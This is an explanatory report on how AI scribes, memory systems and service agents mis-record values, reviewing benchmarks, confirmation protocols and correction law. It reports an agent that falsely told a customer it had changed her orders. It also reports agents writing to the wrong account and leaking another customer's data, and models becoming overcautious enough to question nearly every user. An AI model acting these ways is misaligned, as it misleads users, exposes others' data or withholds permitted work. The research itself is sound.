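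The frog probably did little harm because nobody would believe it. But the same fault could add a threat or an address from a crime drama, which would look normal in a police report. Such an error is easier to trace than the one in Green's letter if somebody compares the report with the body-camera video. A defence lawyer who knows that software drafted the report has a reason to do so. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI use in written reports.

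### Errors missing from case reports

The AI Incident Database includes an account in which an officer tells almost the same story as in the frog case, except that *Harry Potter* was on the television. This could be a second incident or another version of the first.

Case reports can't show how often wrong entries occur, because calculating a rate requires the total number of records checked, including the correct ones. Green's case shows that a false entry can reach another doctor, but not whether this happens in one letter in a thousand or one in a million.

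The errors that people report also differ from the ones they miss. Suppose a scribe makes 10 absurd errors and 1,000 plausible ones, and people find and report 9 of the absurd errors but only 3 of the plausible ones. Absurd errors then make up three-quarters of the reports but only about 1% of all errors. Case reports therefore leave out many of the errors that matter most when deciding what an agent should confirm.

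### When another AI system reads the entry

Many agents store facts from earlier conversations in a memory, which they search when the same user returns. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) explains why mistakes in this memory are hard to trace. A wrong fact looks well formed when the agent stores it, and causes no visible trouble until the agent reads it again, perhaps months later. The agent's answer then sounds fluent whether the fact was wrong from the start or the agent misused a correct one.

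In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested these stages separately. They used language models to write long conversations between an AI assistant and 20 invented users, with a list of the facts that a memory system should store and update. The shorter version has about 30,000 rounds of dialogue, 15,000 facts and 3,467 questions. GPT-4o scored the systems. The table shows results for four of the six systems on the shorter version.

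| Memory system | Facts it stored | False remarks it stored | Updates it made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 35.3% |

The false remarks are the closest match to the clinic's problem. In some conversations, the assistant says something untrue about the user, who neither confirms nor corrects it. A memory system should leave these remarks out, but MemOS stored more than half of them. Implicit confirmation carries the same risk. If the clinic's agent says "Tuesday at ten, then" and Petrie just answers the next question, a memory system may store Tuesday as a fact.

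Memobase stored far fewer false remarks but missed about 85% of the facts it should have stored. MemOS did best on the other measures, though some of the researchers work for MemTensor, which develops it.

When users' circumstances changed, the systems mostly failed to make the update, as Mem0 did in 74.0% of cases, and rarely wrote a wrong new value. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to facts that the system had never stored. In a clinic, a missed update can leave an old phone number on file after the patient has given a new one.

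The systems that stored the most facts also tended to answer the most questions correctly, and Chen and colleagues conclude that storage errors carry over into answers. But comparing scores across six systems doesn't show where a given wrong answer came from. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) uses a test for this in systems that place their whole memory in the model's prompt. When the agent answers wrongly, the error happened during writing if the right value is missing from the memory, and during reading if the value is there.

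Tests that trace individual errors disagree about which stage is to blame:

- In *DynamicMem* (2026), more than 93% of failures came from what the memory system could deliver, rather than from how the model used it.
- In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61–62% of the errors across three systems occurred after the agent had retrieved the relevant memory.
- In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), where agents fill in the details of an action from memory, failure to retrieve the evidence was the largest category even for strong systems. Others included evidence that the agent retrieved but ignored, and long values that lost or changed characters.

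The tests differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. *MemSyco-Bench* examines whether agents rely on memories when they shouldn't, so it gives them many chances to misuse correct memories. *DynamicMem* counts a fact that the system stored but couldn't find as a memory failure, and leaves out failures in which the agent cited no evidence. The design of the memory system also matters. When a memory conflicted with other evidence in *MemSyco-Bench*, 74.1% of errors with the A-Mem system came after retrieval, while 97.3% of errors with SuperMemory came from failing to retrieve the memory.

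Confirming a value before writing it to a record can prevent only errors made up to that point. If a patient confirms her penicillin allergy but the agent later fails to look it up, the confirmation doesn't prevent the error. A clinic should therefore check which stage causes its errors before adding more confirmation questions.

Summarising can also remove important detail from a value the user gave correctly. *MemFail* (2026) gives the example of a user who is "deathly allergic to peanuts", which a memory system might shorten to "allergic to peanuts". The shortened entry is still true, but the next agent can't tell from it how serious the allergy is.

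Memory systems often lose the history of a value as well. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) finds that they can keep a value but lose the record of who supplied it and whether anybody accepted it. The researchers inspected all of the systems' errors about sources. Each system made six to nine errors by misreading what it had stored, but the number caused by missing information varied widely and rose as systems compressed their memories more.

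An agent can reduce this loss by storing a few details with each value: who gave it, when, where in the recording, and whether that person confirmed it. The next reader can then tell an allergy that Petrie confirmed from one that a program inferred. These details have to be copied along with the value, because a copy without them is as hard to trace as before.

### Rights to correct a record

Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have an organisation correct inaccurate data about them, such as a wrong birthday, and fill in missing data, such as an allergy. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. Under Article 19, it must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

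In the United States, the HIPAA privacy rule lets patients ask a healthcare provider or insurer to amend their health records. The provider or insurer has 60 days to act and can extend this once by 30 days. If it agrees, it must attach or link the amendment to the affected entries and make reasonable efforts to inform others who may rely on the wrong information in a way that harms the patient. If it refuses, the patient can add a statement of disagreement.

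In the United States, an organisation can refuse to amend a record on the ground that it is accurate and complete, which can be hard to dispute once the recording is gone. It can also refuse because a different organisation created the information. If Green's case had happened there, her family doctor could have sent her back to the urologist to have the letter amended. If a wrong entry has spread to five organisations, the patient may have to find out where it started before any of them has to change it.

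These rights reduce the loss only when somebody finds the error. Suppose a missed allergy costs £100 if Petrie finds it before anyone relies on it, and £2,100 otherwise. If she has a 5% chance of finding it in time, the expected loss is £2,000, as in the clinic example. Sending patients a copy of their record might double that chance, but the expected loss would only fall to £1,900, so spending £0.30 to ask about the allergy would still clearly be worthwhile.

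### Who pays for a wrong entry

The person who signs a record is usually responsible for it. Doctors Manitoba, which represents doctors in the Canadian province, reminds its members that they are responsible for the accuracy of their notes, whether they, an assistant or an AI scribe wrote the first draft. Professional Social Work reports that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors in AI transcripts. MDA National (2026), an Australian medical insurer, presents doctors with a fictional case in which a patient complains to the regulator and the doctor has to go back to notes that a scribe wrote. Such notes can harm the doctor's defence as well as the patient's care if they leave out something the patient said.

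Liability can change what a clinic decides to confirm. The manager who valued a missed allergy at £40 was just short of the £42.86 break-even point. One successful £30,000 claim for every 10,000 missed allergies would add an expected £3 per missed allergy, bringing the total to £43 and making the question worth asking. But if the doctor is liable and a software company decides when the agent asks, the company has less reason to add the question.

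Orders and other transactions come under different rules. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. Section 10 lets individuals undo the effect of a mistake they made while dealing with another party's automated system, if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the mistake promptly once they learn of it, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and not have benefited from what they received.

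This rule covers only the individual's own errors. A customer who says "fifty licences" but means fifteen may be able to undo the order. If the customer says "fifteen" and the agent records fifty, the customer has to rely on other law, such as the ordinary contract rules on mistakes. The rule also applies only to transactions, so it does not help a patient with a wrong entry in a medical record.

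The official commentary on the act gives two examples of a chance to correct an error: a screen that shows the order before the customer sends it, and a message that repeats the order and waits for the customer to accept it. Both are forms of explicit confirmation. Without such confirmation, the seller risks bearing the loss from a customer's mistake. A customer who has had a fair chance to correct the order loses this right to undo it.

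A seller can therefore benefit from asking customers to confirm even when hardly any of them catch their mistakes. This benefit doesn't count under the cost rule, because asking shifts the loss to the customer without reducing it. A company that counts only its own losses may add confirmations that protect it in a dispute but do little to keep its records accurate.

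## Simulated calls that test exact values

In a simulated call, researchers choose the caller's phone number or medication in advance and can compare it with what the agent stores. Ray and Barres built their September 2026 benchmark, τ-Elicitation, around this comparison. In a live call, it is hard to tell whether a confirmation made the record more accurate, because the clinic doesn't have the correct value to check against.

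### How τ-Elicitation works

Each of the 200 tasks is a call about a record with a missing value. The agent sees the name of the field, asks the caller for the value, logs what it hears and submits the record once. Each of the ten types of value has 20 tasks, 10 easy and 10 hard. Hard names are rare, for example, and hard email addresses contain more symbols. Ordinary code scores each task, and a single wrong character counts as a failure.

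The caller is a simulated user with a synthetic voice. It gives any value the agent asks for, spells accurately and corrects wrong read-backs, but never volunteers information. In some calls it also has a habit of real callers, such as saying "zed" for Z or restarting a spelling halfway through. None of these habits had a detectable effect on success, although mispronounced values added 26 seconds to a call because the agents asked for more spelling.

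Every agent attempts each task in three sound environments. One is an ordinary call, one adds background noise, muffling and short gaps in the audio, and one adds interruptions and murmurs such as "mm-hmm". The agent passes only if it stores the right value in all three.

Requiring an agent to succeed every time a call is repeated is a much stricter test than a single call. Ray and Barres ran one agent three times on 200 tasks in the ordinary environment. It succeeded on 74.5%, 75.5% and 77.0% of the tasks in the three runs, but only 103 tasks succeeded every time. Another 86 succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a company that tries its agent once on each kind of value learns little about how reliable it is. *EVA-Bench* (2026) reports the same problem across 12 voice systems, whose best performance was consistently higher than their reliable performance.

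### Agents with and without a fixed protocol

Ray and Barres tested each agent on the same tasks under two sets of instructions, for a total of 4,800 calls. Both sets require an exactly correct record and forbid guessing. The first suggests checking letter by letter when unsure, but lets the agent decide when and how to check. The second requires the agent to ask for the value, read it back or have the caller spell it, correct any mistake, and get a confirmation before submitting.

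| Voice model | Passed when the agent decided | Passed with the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 15.0% | 45.5% |
| OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, very high reasoning | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 13.5% | 37% |
| xAI's Grok Voice | 41% | 54% |

The protocol helped every agent and made calls 21 to 28 seconds longer. Success in a single environment rose by 15 to 37 percentage points, so each additional correct value took one to three minutes of call time. Hospital laboratories spent about six minutes on read-back for each error they corrected. The protocol takes less time per corrected error mainly because voice agents make many more errors than nurses do.

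Grok gained the least, probably because it already checked nearly every value without the protocol. More reasoning did not replace the protocol. It raised the OpenAI model's score slightly when the model had no protocol, and lowered the score when it had one.

Even with the protocol and an ideal caller, the best agent failed almost half the tasks, all of which the text version had passed. Two reviewers examined 90 failed calls and attributed 81 to the agent and two to the simulated caller. Of those 81, 42 were transcription errors and 16 were logic errors. The reviewers couldn't agree on the type of error for most of the rest.

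Some values were much harder than others. When the agents decided for themselves, they passed 60% of the tasks with dates and 47% of those with phone numbers, but only 30% with people's names, 10% with street addresses, 8% with email addresses and 2% with medications. Dates and phone numbers have a strict format that rules out most mishearings. The medications all came from a standard American list of drug names, but the agents didn't have the list.

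A clinic could give its agent such a list, which would probably help with Petrie's penicillin. But the agent could still pick a real drug with a similar name, like the scribe that turned Cetraben into cetirizine.

### Noticing a doubtful value

An agent has to detect that a value may be wrong before it can correct it. The OpenAI model with very high reasoning checked 66% of the values it had initially misheard and 50% of those it had heard correctly. Gemini's figures were almost the same, at 64% and 50%. Both models could therefore partly distinguish wrong values from right ones, but they left about a third of the wrong ones unchecked. Grok checked 94% of the wrong values and 96% of the right ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

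All the agents put more effort into checking hard or unfamiliar values. Only Grok put more effort into checking when there was noise, and no agent did for whichever of the five caller voices it understood worst. In ordinary calls, the gap in success rate between an agent's best and worst voices was 15 points for Grok, 27 for the OpenAI model and 28 for Gemini.

The best voice also varied by model. Grok and the OpenAI model did best with an elderly woman's voice and Gemini with a young Chinese woman's, though each voice appeared in too few calls to rank the voices reliably. A rule such as "check more often when the caller has a foreign accent" would suit some models better than others, so a company would have to measure which callers its own agent misunderstands.

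### Why most checks failed to repair the error

When the agents checked a wrong value, they usually still stored a wrong one. The OpenAI model repaired 27% of these errors, Gemini 37% and Grok 24%. The agents often kept their original mistake or invented a replacement, even though the caller had spelled the value accurately or corrected the read-back.

Ray and Barres also broke down 347 wrong first captures by what the agent did next.

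| What the agent did | Share that ended right |
|---|---|
| Neither spelling nor read-back | 10% |
| Read-back only | 26% |
| Spelling only | 24% |
| Both | 35% |

These figures don't show how much each step helps, because the agents chose when to use it. The combination works better than 35% suggests if they used both steps mostly on the hardest values, and less well if they used both mostly on phone numbers, which are easier to repair. The comparison between the two sets of instructions doesn't have this weakness, but the protocol changes several steps at once, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributes.

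Getting better at correcting misheard values would help more than getting better at noticing them. Out of every 100 values, the OpenAI model heard 31 correctly at first. It checked about 46 of the 69 wrong ones and corrected 12 of those, and about two of the unchecked ones also ended up correct. That makes 45 correct values, close to the 44.5% it achieved in ordinary calls.

It would have ended with about 50 correct values if it had checked all 69 wrong ones at the same repair rate, and with 79 if it had repaired all 46 that it did check.

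The repair rate would probably be even lower with real callers, because they don't notice every mistake in a read-back. Air traffic controllers catch about 78% of them. If callers did equally well and every repair depended on their objection, the 26% repair rate for read-back alone would fall to about 20%. At that rate, the clinic's £0.30 question about a phone number would be worth asking only if the agent got more than 7.5% of phone numbers wrong.

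Ray and Barres don't report how often a check turned a correct value into a wrong one. That omission matters most for agents like Grok, which check almost everything and so ask about many values that are already correct.

### Several values in one call

Most forms have more than one field, and even a small error rate per field adds up quickly across a form. If each field independently has a 77% chance of being right, the chance that all n fields on a form are right is 0.77^n.

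| Fields | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 6, as on the clinic's form | 21% |

Ray and Barres used the first three figures as a baseline for calls that asked for up to three values. In the three-field calls, 75% of the individual values were right and 53% of the calls had no mistake. If errors were independent, only 42% of the calls would have had no mistake. The errors therefore tended to occur in the same calls, perhaps because the agent had trouble with a particular voice. So if Petrie has to correct her birthday, the agent has more reason to check her phone number too.

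In another version of the test, each value was checked before the agent moved on to the next, and the agent could try again after an error. The share of calls with every value correct rose from 64% to 82%, and the share of correct values rose from 78% to 86%. The agents had the protocol in both versions, so this gain was in addition to any from the protocol. Ray and Barres added the checks and the retries together, so their separate effects are unknown. An early check can stop one mistake from affecting the rest of the call, and a second attempt can succeed by luck, because many tasks succeed in one run and fail in the next.

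A clinic can't always copy this method, because it uses the benchmark's correct answers to detect a wrong value before asking for another attempt. The clinic could compare Petrie's birthday with the one on file, but it has nothing to compare a new phone number with.

### Names and emails that block the whole call

In a longer service call, the agent has to find the customer's account before it can do anything else. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly older voice models from the same three companies on 278 tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agents completed 31–51% of the tasks with clear audio and 26–38% with noise, accents and interruptions, while GPT-5 completed 85% in text.

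The agents had instructions to ask customers to spell their names and email addresses, and to ask again if the account search failed. Identifying the customer was still the main obstacle in the 91 failed calls that two reviewers examined. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even after hearing them letter by letter, and they couldn't handle the customer's request without finding the account.

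One call shows how many ways an agent can fail after a good check. A simulated customer, Mei Patel, wanted to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct her address. Before she had given any personal details, the agent searched for an email address she had never mentioned. The search found nobody, so the agent asked for her name and postcode, which she spelled out. It then read out the address on file, 443 Maple Drive, and she corrected it to 445. The agent updated her profile correctly.

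Patel next asked the agent to put the new address on all her orders. It offered to change one, she agreed, and it told her it had made the change. It hadn't, and it never exchanged the puzzle either. The invented email address could have done more harm by opening another customer's account.

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, found similar problems in 242 telecom and retail conversations. The speech recogniser got names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses wrong. Telecom customers who gave their phone number in exactly the format the agent requested often had to repeat it, and more of them ended up with a human agent. Spelling out a name sometimes didn't help.

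Singh and colleagues give no counts for these failures, so their logs are evidence of the pattern but can't be used to calculate a repair rate. The conversations also seem to come from a benchmark rather than from live customers, since each has an ideal version for comparison. One of the three human scorers judged that only 42% of the agents' confirmations and clarifying questions were necessary in telecom, and 44% in retail. But the scorers sometimes disagreed widely. For one group of telecom calls, their figures were 48%, 62% and 83%.

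### How simulated callers differ from Petrie

Simulated callers make some parts of the agent's job too easy. They know their details, don't lose patience with a long spelling and, in τ-Elicitation, correct every wrong read-back. Ray and colleagues say their simulated callers have perfect memory and more patience than real users. The callers in both benchmarks also receive the agent's words as text, so they can't mishear "thirtieth" as "thirteenth" in a read-back date. This hides some errors in the agent's speech. In τ-Elicitation, 2–4% of the agents' utterances had a clear defect, such as a missing or mispronounced word.

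Other parts of the simulation are harder than real life. Half of the values in τ-Elicitation are difficult by design, and the caller never offers help without being asked. A real caller named Petrie might say "Petrie with an i-e" unprompted. The agents first misheard 42–69% of the values, but this range is a poor estimate for an ordinary clinic. The comparison between agents with and without a protocol is more likely to carry over, although real callers may hang up during the extra 21 to 28 seconds.

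Both benchmarks use only English and synthetic voices. A person with a real accent, or one who spells in another language, could be easier or harder to understand than the voices in these recordings.

The researchers' employers also have an interest in the results. Ray works for Sierra and Barres for Mercor, and both companies supported τ-Elicitation. Sierra describes its experience of building and deploying agents in its announcement of *τ³-Bench*, a related set of tests. A company that builds agents on other firms' models may benefit if those models look unreliable on their own and much better with added instructions. However, the exact-match scoring leaves little room for judgement, and the code is public, so outsiders can repeat the test.

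### Asking only about the doubtful words

Spelling out a whole email address is tedious if the agent missed only one part of it. In two methods from 2026, the agent looks for the doubtful part of a transcript and asks about only that part.

Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, built a program that runs alongside a speech recogniser. For each word, it estimates how many errors the speaker would fix by repeating it:

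m = e[(1 − d) + dℓ]

Here e is the chance of a fixable error at that word or in the gap before it, d is the chance that such an error consists of missing words, and ℓ is the number of words missing. If e is 0.5, d is 0.4 and ℓ is 3, repeating the word should fix 0.9 errors.

The program applies the cost rule to words instead of fields. It subtracts a small penalty for each word the speaker would have to repeat and adds up the results over a stretch of speech. If the total exceeds the penalty for interrupting, it asks a question such as "What did you say before 'the number'?" A language model then uses the answer to revise only that stretch.

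The estimate leaves out errors that repetition wouldn't fix. Parashar and colleagues trained the program on conversations recorded simultaneously by distant and nearby microphones. The program learned to ask for a repetition when the two transcripts differed, and not to ask when both contained the same wrong word, as can happen with words that sound alike.

In meeting recordings where the recogniser had a word error rate of 30%, the questions removed 23% of the errors when a synthetic voice gave the answers and 16% when the answers came from the nearby microphones. Both results required about five interruptions per minute of speech, which few callers would accept. The word error rate, like the slot error rate, gives every mistake equal weight.

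Some of the questions introduced errors into correct transcripts. In one meeting, the recogniser had correctly written "there something like that", but the program asked for a repetition and the recogniser then output "there's". In another case, the recogniser had correctly transcribed "menu" twice, but after a needless question the language model deleted one of the two. Parashar and colleagues give these as examples and don't report how often such errors happen.

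The system in *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also diagnoses why the recogniser failed. If noise seems to be the cause, it asks the speaker to repeat the words or move somewhere quieter. If the sound is clear but the word is unfamiliar, it asks what the speaker meant or requests a spelling. It can ask up to three rounds of questions. The table compares this system with a language model that corrects the transcript without asking anyone.

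| Speech | Word error rate at first | After correction without questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News read aloud in clear conditions | 4.23% | 3.78% | 3.77% |
| English with an Indian accent | 6.08% | 5.84% | 4.72% |
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.57% | 17.08% | 12.12% |

For clear speech, the questions worked no better than automatic correction. They helped with accents and noise, where often none of the recogniser's guesses contained the right words. An agent could therefore try to resolve a doubt from context first and ask only when the line is bad or a name is unfamiliar.

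A simulated user with a clear voice gave the answers in this test. When Peng and colleagues gave the simulated user the original speaker's accent, the error rate for Indian-accented speech fell only to 5.15%. They also tried simulated users who paraphrased vaguely or refused to answer follow-up questions, and the quality of the system's final responses barely changed. This is reassuring about difficult callers, but the users' replies reached the system as text, and a response can be good even if it misspells a name.

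Questions made some transcripts worse here too. In a version where replies arrived as text, at most 1.2% of the transcripts of news and accented speech got worse, compared with about 5.5% of those from podcasts, audiobooks and online videos. Peng and colleagues suspect that ambiguous reference transcripts explain part of the higher figure. In another case, a user said "We were dunzo", slang for "finished", and spelled out the last word when the system asked, but the system still wrote "Zoe".

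The system can ask only about errors it detects. It flagged nothing in about a quarter of the noisy recordings that contained errors, so their transcripts did not improve. The questions that a language-model judge rated worst were mostly about words missing from the transcript, which the system had never received.

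## Simulated service desks that test writes to databases

An agent can hear every digit correctly and still change the wrong customer's record, or change the right one before the customer has agreed. Researchers study these errors with simulated service desks, where the agent talks to a simulated user by text, which rules out mishearing. The agent uses tools to search and change a small database, which the researchers can inspect afterwards.

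### The confirmation rule in τ-bench

Sierra released τ-bench in 2024, and later studies still use its tasks. One set takes place in an online shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, the other at an airline with 2,000 reservations. A written company policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to the database, such as a return or a cancellation, and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. The shop's software rejects some mistakes, such as a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but it doesn't check whether the agent asked for confirmation.

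After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's replies contained the necessary information. In one task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle. An agent that returns it without asking leaves the database in the same state as one that lists the details and waits for her answer, so both pass. Sierra acknowledged this gap at the time. A skipped confirmation lowers the score only if the agent also made a mistake that the customer would have corrected. Needless confirmations don't lower it either, so the score is a poor guide to when an agent should ask.

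*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap with three models from 2026 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Two language models judged whether each write had followed the policy and had the customer's permission, and a person settled disagreements. By the paper's figures, 30 of the 366 conversations that passed the usual scoring (8%) contained an unsafe write. For Gemini 3.6 Flash on the airline tasks, 11 of 36 did. These counts include every kind of policy breach, not only skipped confirmations.

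*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) counted skipped confirmations separately for two small open models on τ-bench. GPT-OSS-20B made a change without a summary and an explicit "yes" in 10.7% of airline conversations, and GLM-4-9B did so in 20.7%. In retail conversations, the figures were 0.0% and 0.6%. The same rule can therefore work much better at one service desk than at another.

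### Assumptions behind a request

A customer's "yes" helps little if the agent has the wrong record open. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, approach this problem through linguistics, where a presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits. Under their standard, an agent may act only if every such assumption meets one of these conditions:

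- The agent has seen that it holds, for example because a complete search returned one reservation.
- The user has answered a question about it, for example by saying which flight to cancel.
- The agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

An agent has "seen" that an assumption holds if the assumption is true in every database state that could have produced what the agent has observed. If it is true in none of those states, the evidence refutes it, and if it is true in only some, the question is open. For example, a search that shows one reservation but gives a total of two refutes the assumption that there is only one. A search that only ever returns the first match leaves that assumption open, even when there is just one reservation.

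This is stricter than the cost rule because it ignores how likely a second match is. An agent whose search returns only the first match would have to ask every customer, even if only one in a million shared a name with another. That would tire customers for almost no benefit. The two approaches agree when a search can show whether there is a second match, since searching takes none of the customer's attention.

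### Why an agent can't always ask selectively

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no agent can ask for confirmation more often in one database than in another if everything it can look up is the same in both. Suppose one database has a single Sophia Silva and the other has two, but the agent's lookups return the same results in both. The agent starts from the same instruction, so it chooses its first step with the same probabilities. The search returns the same result, so the probabilities for the next step are also the same, and so on until the agent acts or asks. If it acts without asking 95% of the time when there is one match, it also does so 95% of the time when there are two.

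When the lookups differ slightly, the limit becomes:

|a₁ − a₂| ≤ d

Here a₁ is the probability that the agent acts before asking anything when there is one match, and a₂ is the same probability when there are two. The distance d is the most that the probability of any set of possible transcripts differs between the two databases. If d is 0.05, a₁ and a₂ can differ by at most five percentage points.

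A more capable model, an extra instruction, or a second program that reads the same transcript can't remove this limit, because each would make the agent act less often by the same amount in both cases. To ask only the customers who share a name, the agent needs a lookup that returns different results for them than for other customers.

### Records that a search lists, counts or hides

In the experiments, an agent with a one-sentence description of its role received a request such as the one about Sophia Silva. It could search, open a record and carry out one irreversible action. Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 such requests and ran each five times per condition with 36 earlier models. They also ran selected conditions with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, the newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026. The table shows how often agents acted. When two records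 matched, they should never have acted, because the request did not indicate which one the user meant.

| Matches | What the search showed | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |
| Two | One record and a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | One record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
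| Two | One record and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

Most earlier agents could report the total when asked, so they failed to use information they had. They made the mistake in 8% of runs where they opened the second record and 74% of runs where they didn't. This comparison doesn't prove that opening the record prevents the mistake, because more cautious agents may open more records. The difference between listing and counting is firmer evidence, because the researchers chose what each search showed.

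Whenever the search reported a total of two, the newest models opened the second record and then didn't act. When nothing signalled a second match, they behaved almost exactly as they did with one, as the proof predicts. The note's vague warning made these models too cautious. Even when there was just one match, they acted in only 4–13% of runs with the note, so they questioned nearly everyone.

Reassurance from the user made some agents less careful. When the request ended with "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", the 18 agents that reliably acted on a single match ignored a total of two matches in 78% of runs, up from 65% without that sentence. GLM-4.7's rate rose from 9% to 95%, and it almost stopped opening the second record.

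A false statement about the record in hand had the opposite effect. When a user asked to delete a folder and the search showed one item in it, 27 agents deleted the folder in 67% of runs, but in only 28% when the user also said it was empty. The agents seem to have checked the user's statement about the folder but accepted statements about other records without checking. A clinic's agent has more reason to check statements about other records, since Petrie can't know whether another Joan Petrie is a patient there.

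Zhao and colleagues also tried instructing the agent to stay within what the user's words authorise and, if several records fit or a record contradicted the user, to report the problem and ask. When a total of two was displayed, earlier agents acted in 9% of runs with the instruction, instead of 54%. But averaging the results for each agent shows that their rate of acting on a single, unambiguous record also fell, from 80% to about 45%. Seven of the 36 agents used the instruction selectively, while 16 nearly stopped acting.

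Telling the user afterwards, while the action can still be undone, worked poorly. When the researchers made the action reversible for 13 earlier agents, those that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted despite a total of two matches, and 11 of them mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs.

### Two customers with the same name

No two customers in τ-bench's shop share a name and postcode, so Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks and ran 13 earlier agents on them. The shop's original search returns only the first match. When the added customer came first in the database, the agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whether it was the right one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol did so in 18 of 80 conversations.

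The researchers then compared other searches. In this table, the simulated customer knows their street and gives it if asked. A leak means the agent revealed a detail from the other person's account, such as an order number or full address.

| Search | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data leaked | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no second customer | – | – | 66.0% |
| Original, with the other customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
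| All matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| All matches, with part of each street address hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Listing every match prevented most wrong writes but let agents read both customers' profiles. Hiding part of each address reduced the leaks but left the street names visible. Agents then asked customers to choose between two addresses, and named the other person's street in 64% of the conversations the researchers could check.

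The street check avoids this by withholding both accounts when two customers match. The search returns an error requiring a street address, the agent asks the customer for it, and the search then returns an account only if the address matches. If the customer knows their street and answers truthfully, the agent can't open the other account, so the two zeros follow from the design. The useful finding is that agents completed as many tasks with the street check as they did when there was no second customer.

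A clinic could use the same method to tell its two Joan Petries apart, but it's harder over the phone. In Ray and Barres's calls, voice agents without a fixed protocol rarely stored the right street address. The street check is easier because it accepts just a house number and the first word of the street name, but some callers could still fail it because the agent misheard them. Petrie could also fail if she is calling to report a move. Passing the check doesn't prove the caller is Petrie, because anyone who knows her address can pass it.

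The agent also has to ask a question whose answer would differ between the two records. When the search listed both customers, the agents changed the wrong account in 86 conversations with users who had only their original instructions. In 67 of these, the agent had first raised a doubt about the account, and in 36 of those 67, the simulated customer had simply confirmed the agent's choice before the write. These customers didn't know their own email address and often picked one the agent had listed, which few real people would do. But a real Joan Petrie would also say yes to "Are you Joan Petrie?", whichever record the agent had open.

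The researchers created every duplicate, so the quarter of conversations with a wrong write does not estimate the rate at real companies. They also had a language model examine 418 search tools and found only four that clearly return just the first of several matches, three of them in benchmarks. Among tools outside benchmarks that limit their results, about 40% give no sign that more exist, but nearly all of these return at least ten records, so a second Joan Petrie would usually appear.

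### Tying a "yes" to one action

Even with the right record open, the details can change after the customer has agreed to them. Suppose a traveller approves flights for two passengers, then changes the date for one of them. If the agent relies on the earlier approval, it will book a flight the traveller never approved, but reconfirming the whole booking would mean asking again about the passenger whose flight hasn't changed.

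Wang and colleagues built software that tracks what each approval covers. It stores the user's permissions, facts from the database and anything calculated from them, and gives each item a version number. When an item changes, the software cancels only the approvals that depend on it. If the fare for one passenger rises from $80 to $120 and the user set a limit of $100, the software holds that booking until the user sets a new limit, but the other passenger's approval remains valid.

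Before each write, the software decides whether to allow it, block it or request whatever is missing. It checks again immediately before the write and sends the call it checked. If the confirmation message is generated from that same call, the agent can't confirm one date and store another, but a wrong date that Petrie doesn't notice will still be stored.

Across the three models and both desks, tasks with an unsafe write fell from 75 to 8 out of 492. The share of tasks completed rose or stayed the same in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, with DeepSeek V4 Flash in the shop, it fell from 87.7% to 85.1%. The agents used about 62,000 to 99,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, which Wang and colleagues describe as moderate, and the software doesn't call another model. Development may be the larger burden, since someone has to write down what every action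 depends on, and a mistake there carries over into the approvals.

The software also asks for separate approval of a write's consequences. For example, a customer who pays a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 voucher loses the remaining $152, and may agree to the booking without noticing. Without this extra approval, the number of airline tasks with an unsafe write rose from 6 to 18 out of 150.

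A version that cancelled all approvals after each change and requested every missing item was no safer. It also had 18 unsafe tasks, and it completed fewer tasks with all three models. The simulated customers never got tired, so this version might do even worse with real people.

### Having a model check each write

A developer can also have a model review each proposed write before it reaches the database. Sah and colleagues tested this on τ-bench by having one model plan, act and check its own actions in separate steps. If the check failed, the model got the reason and up to three attempts to revise the action. In one version, the instructions for the checking step included the company's rules.

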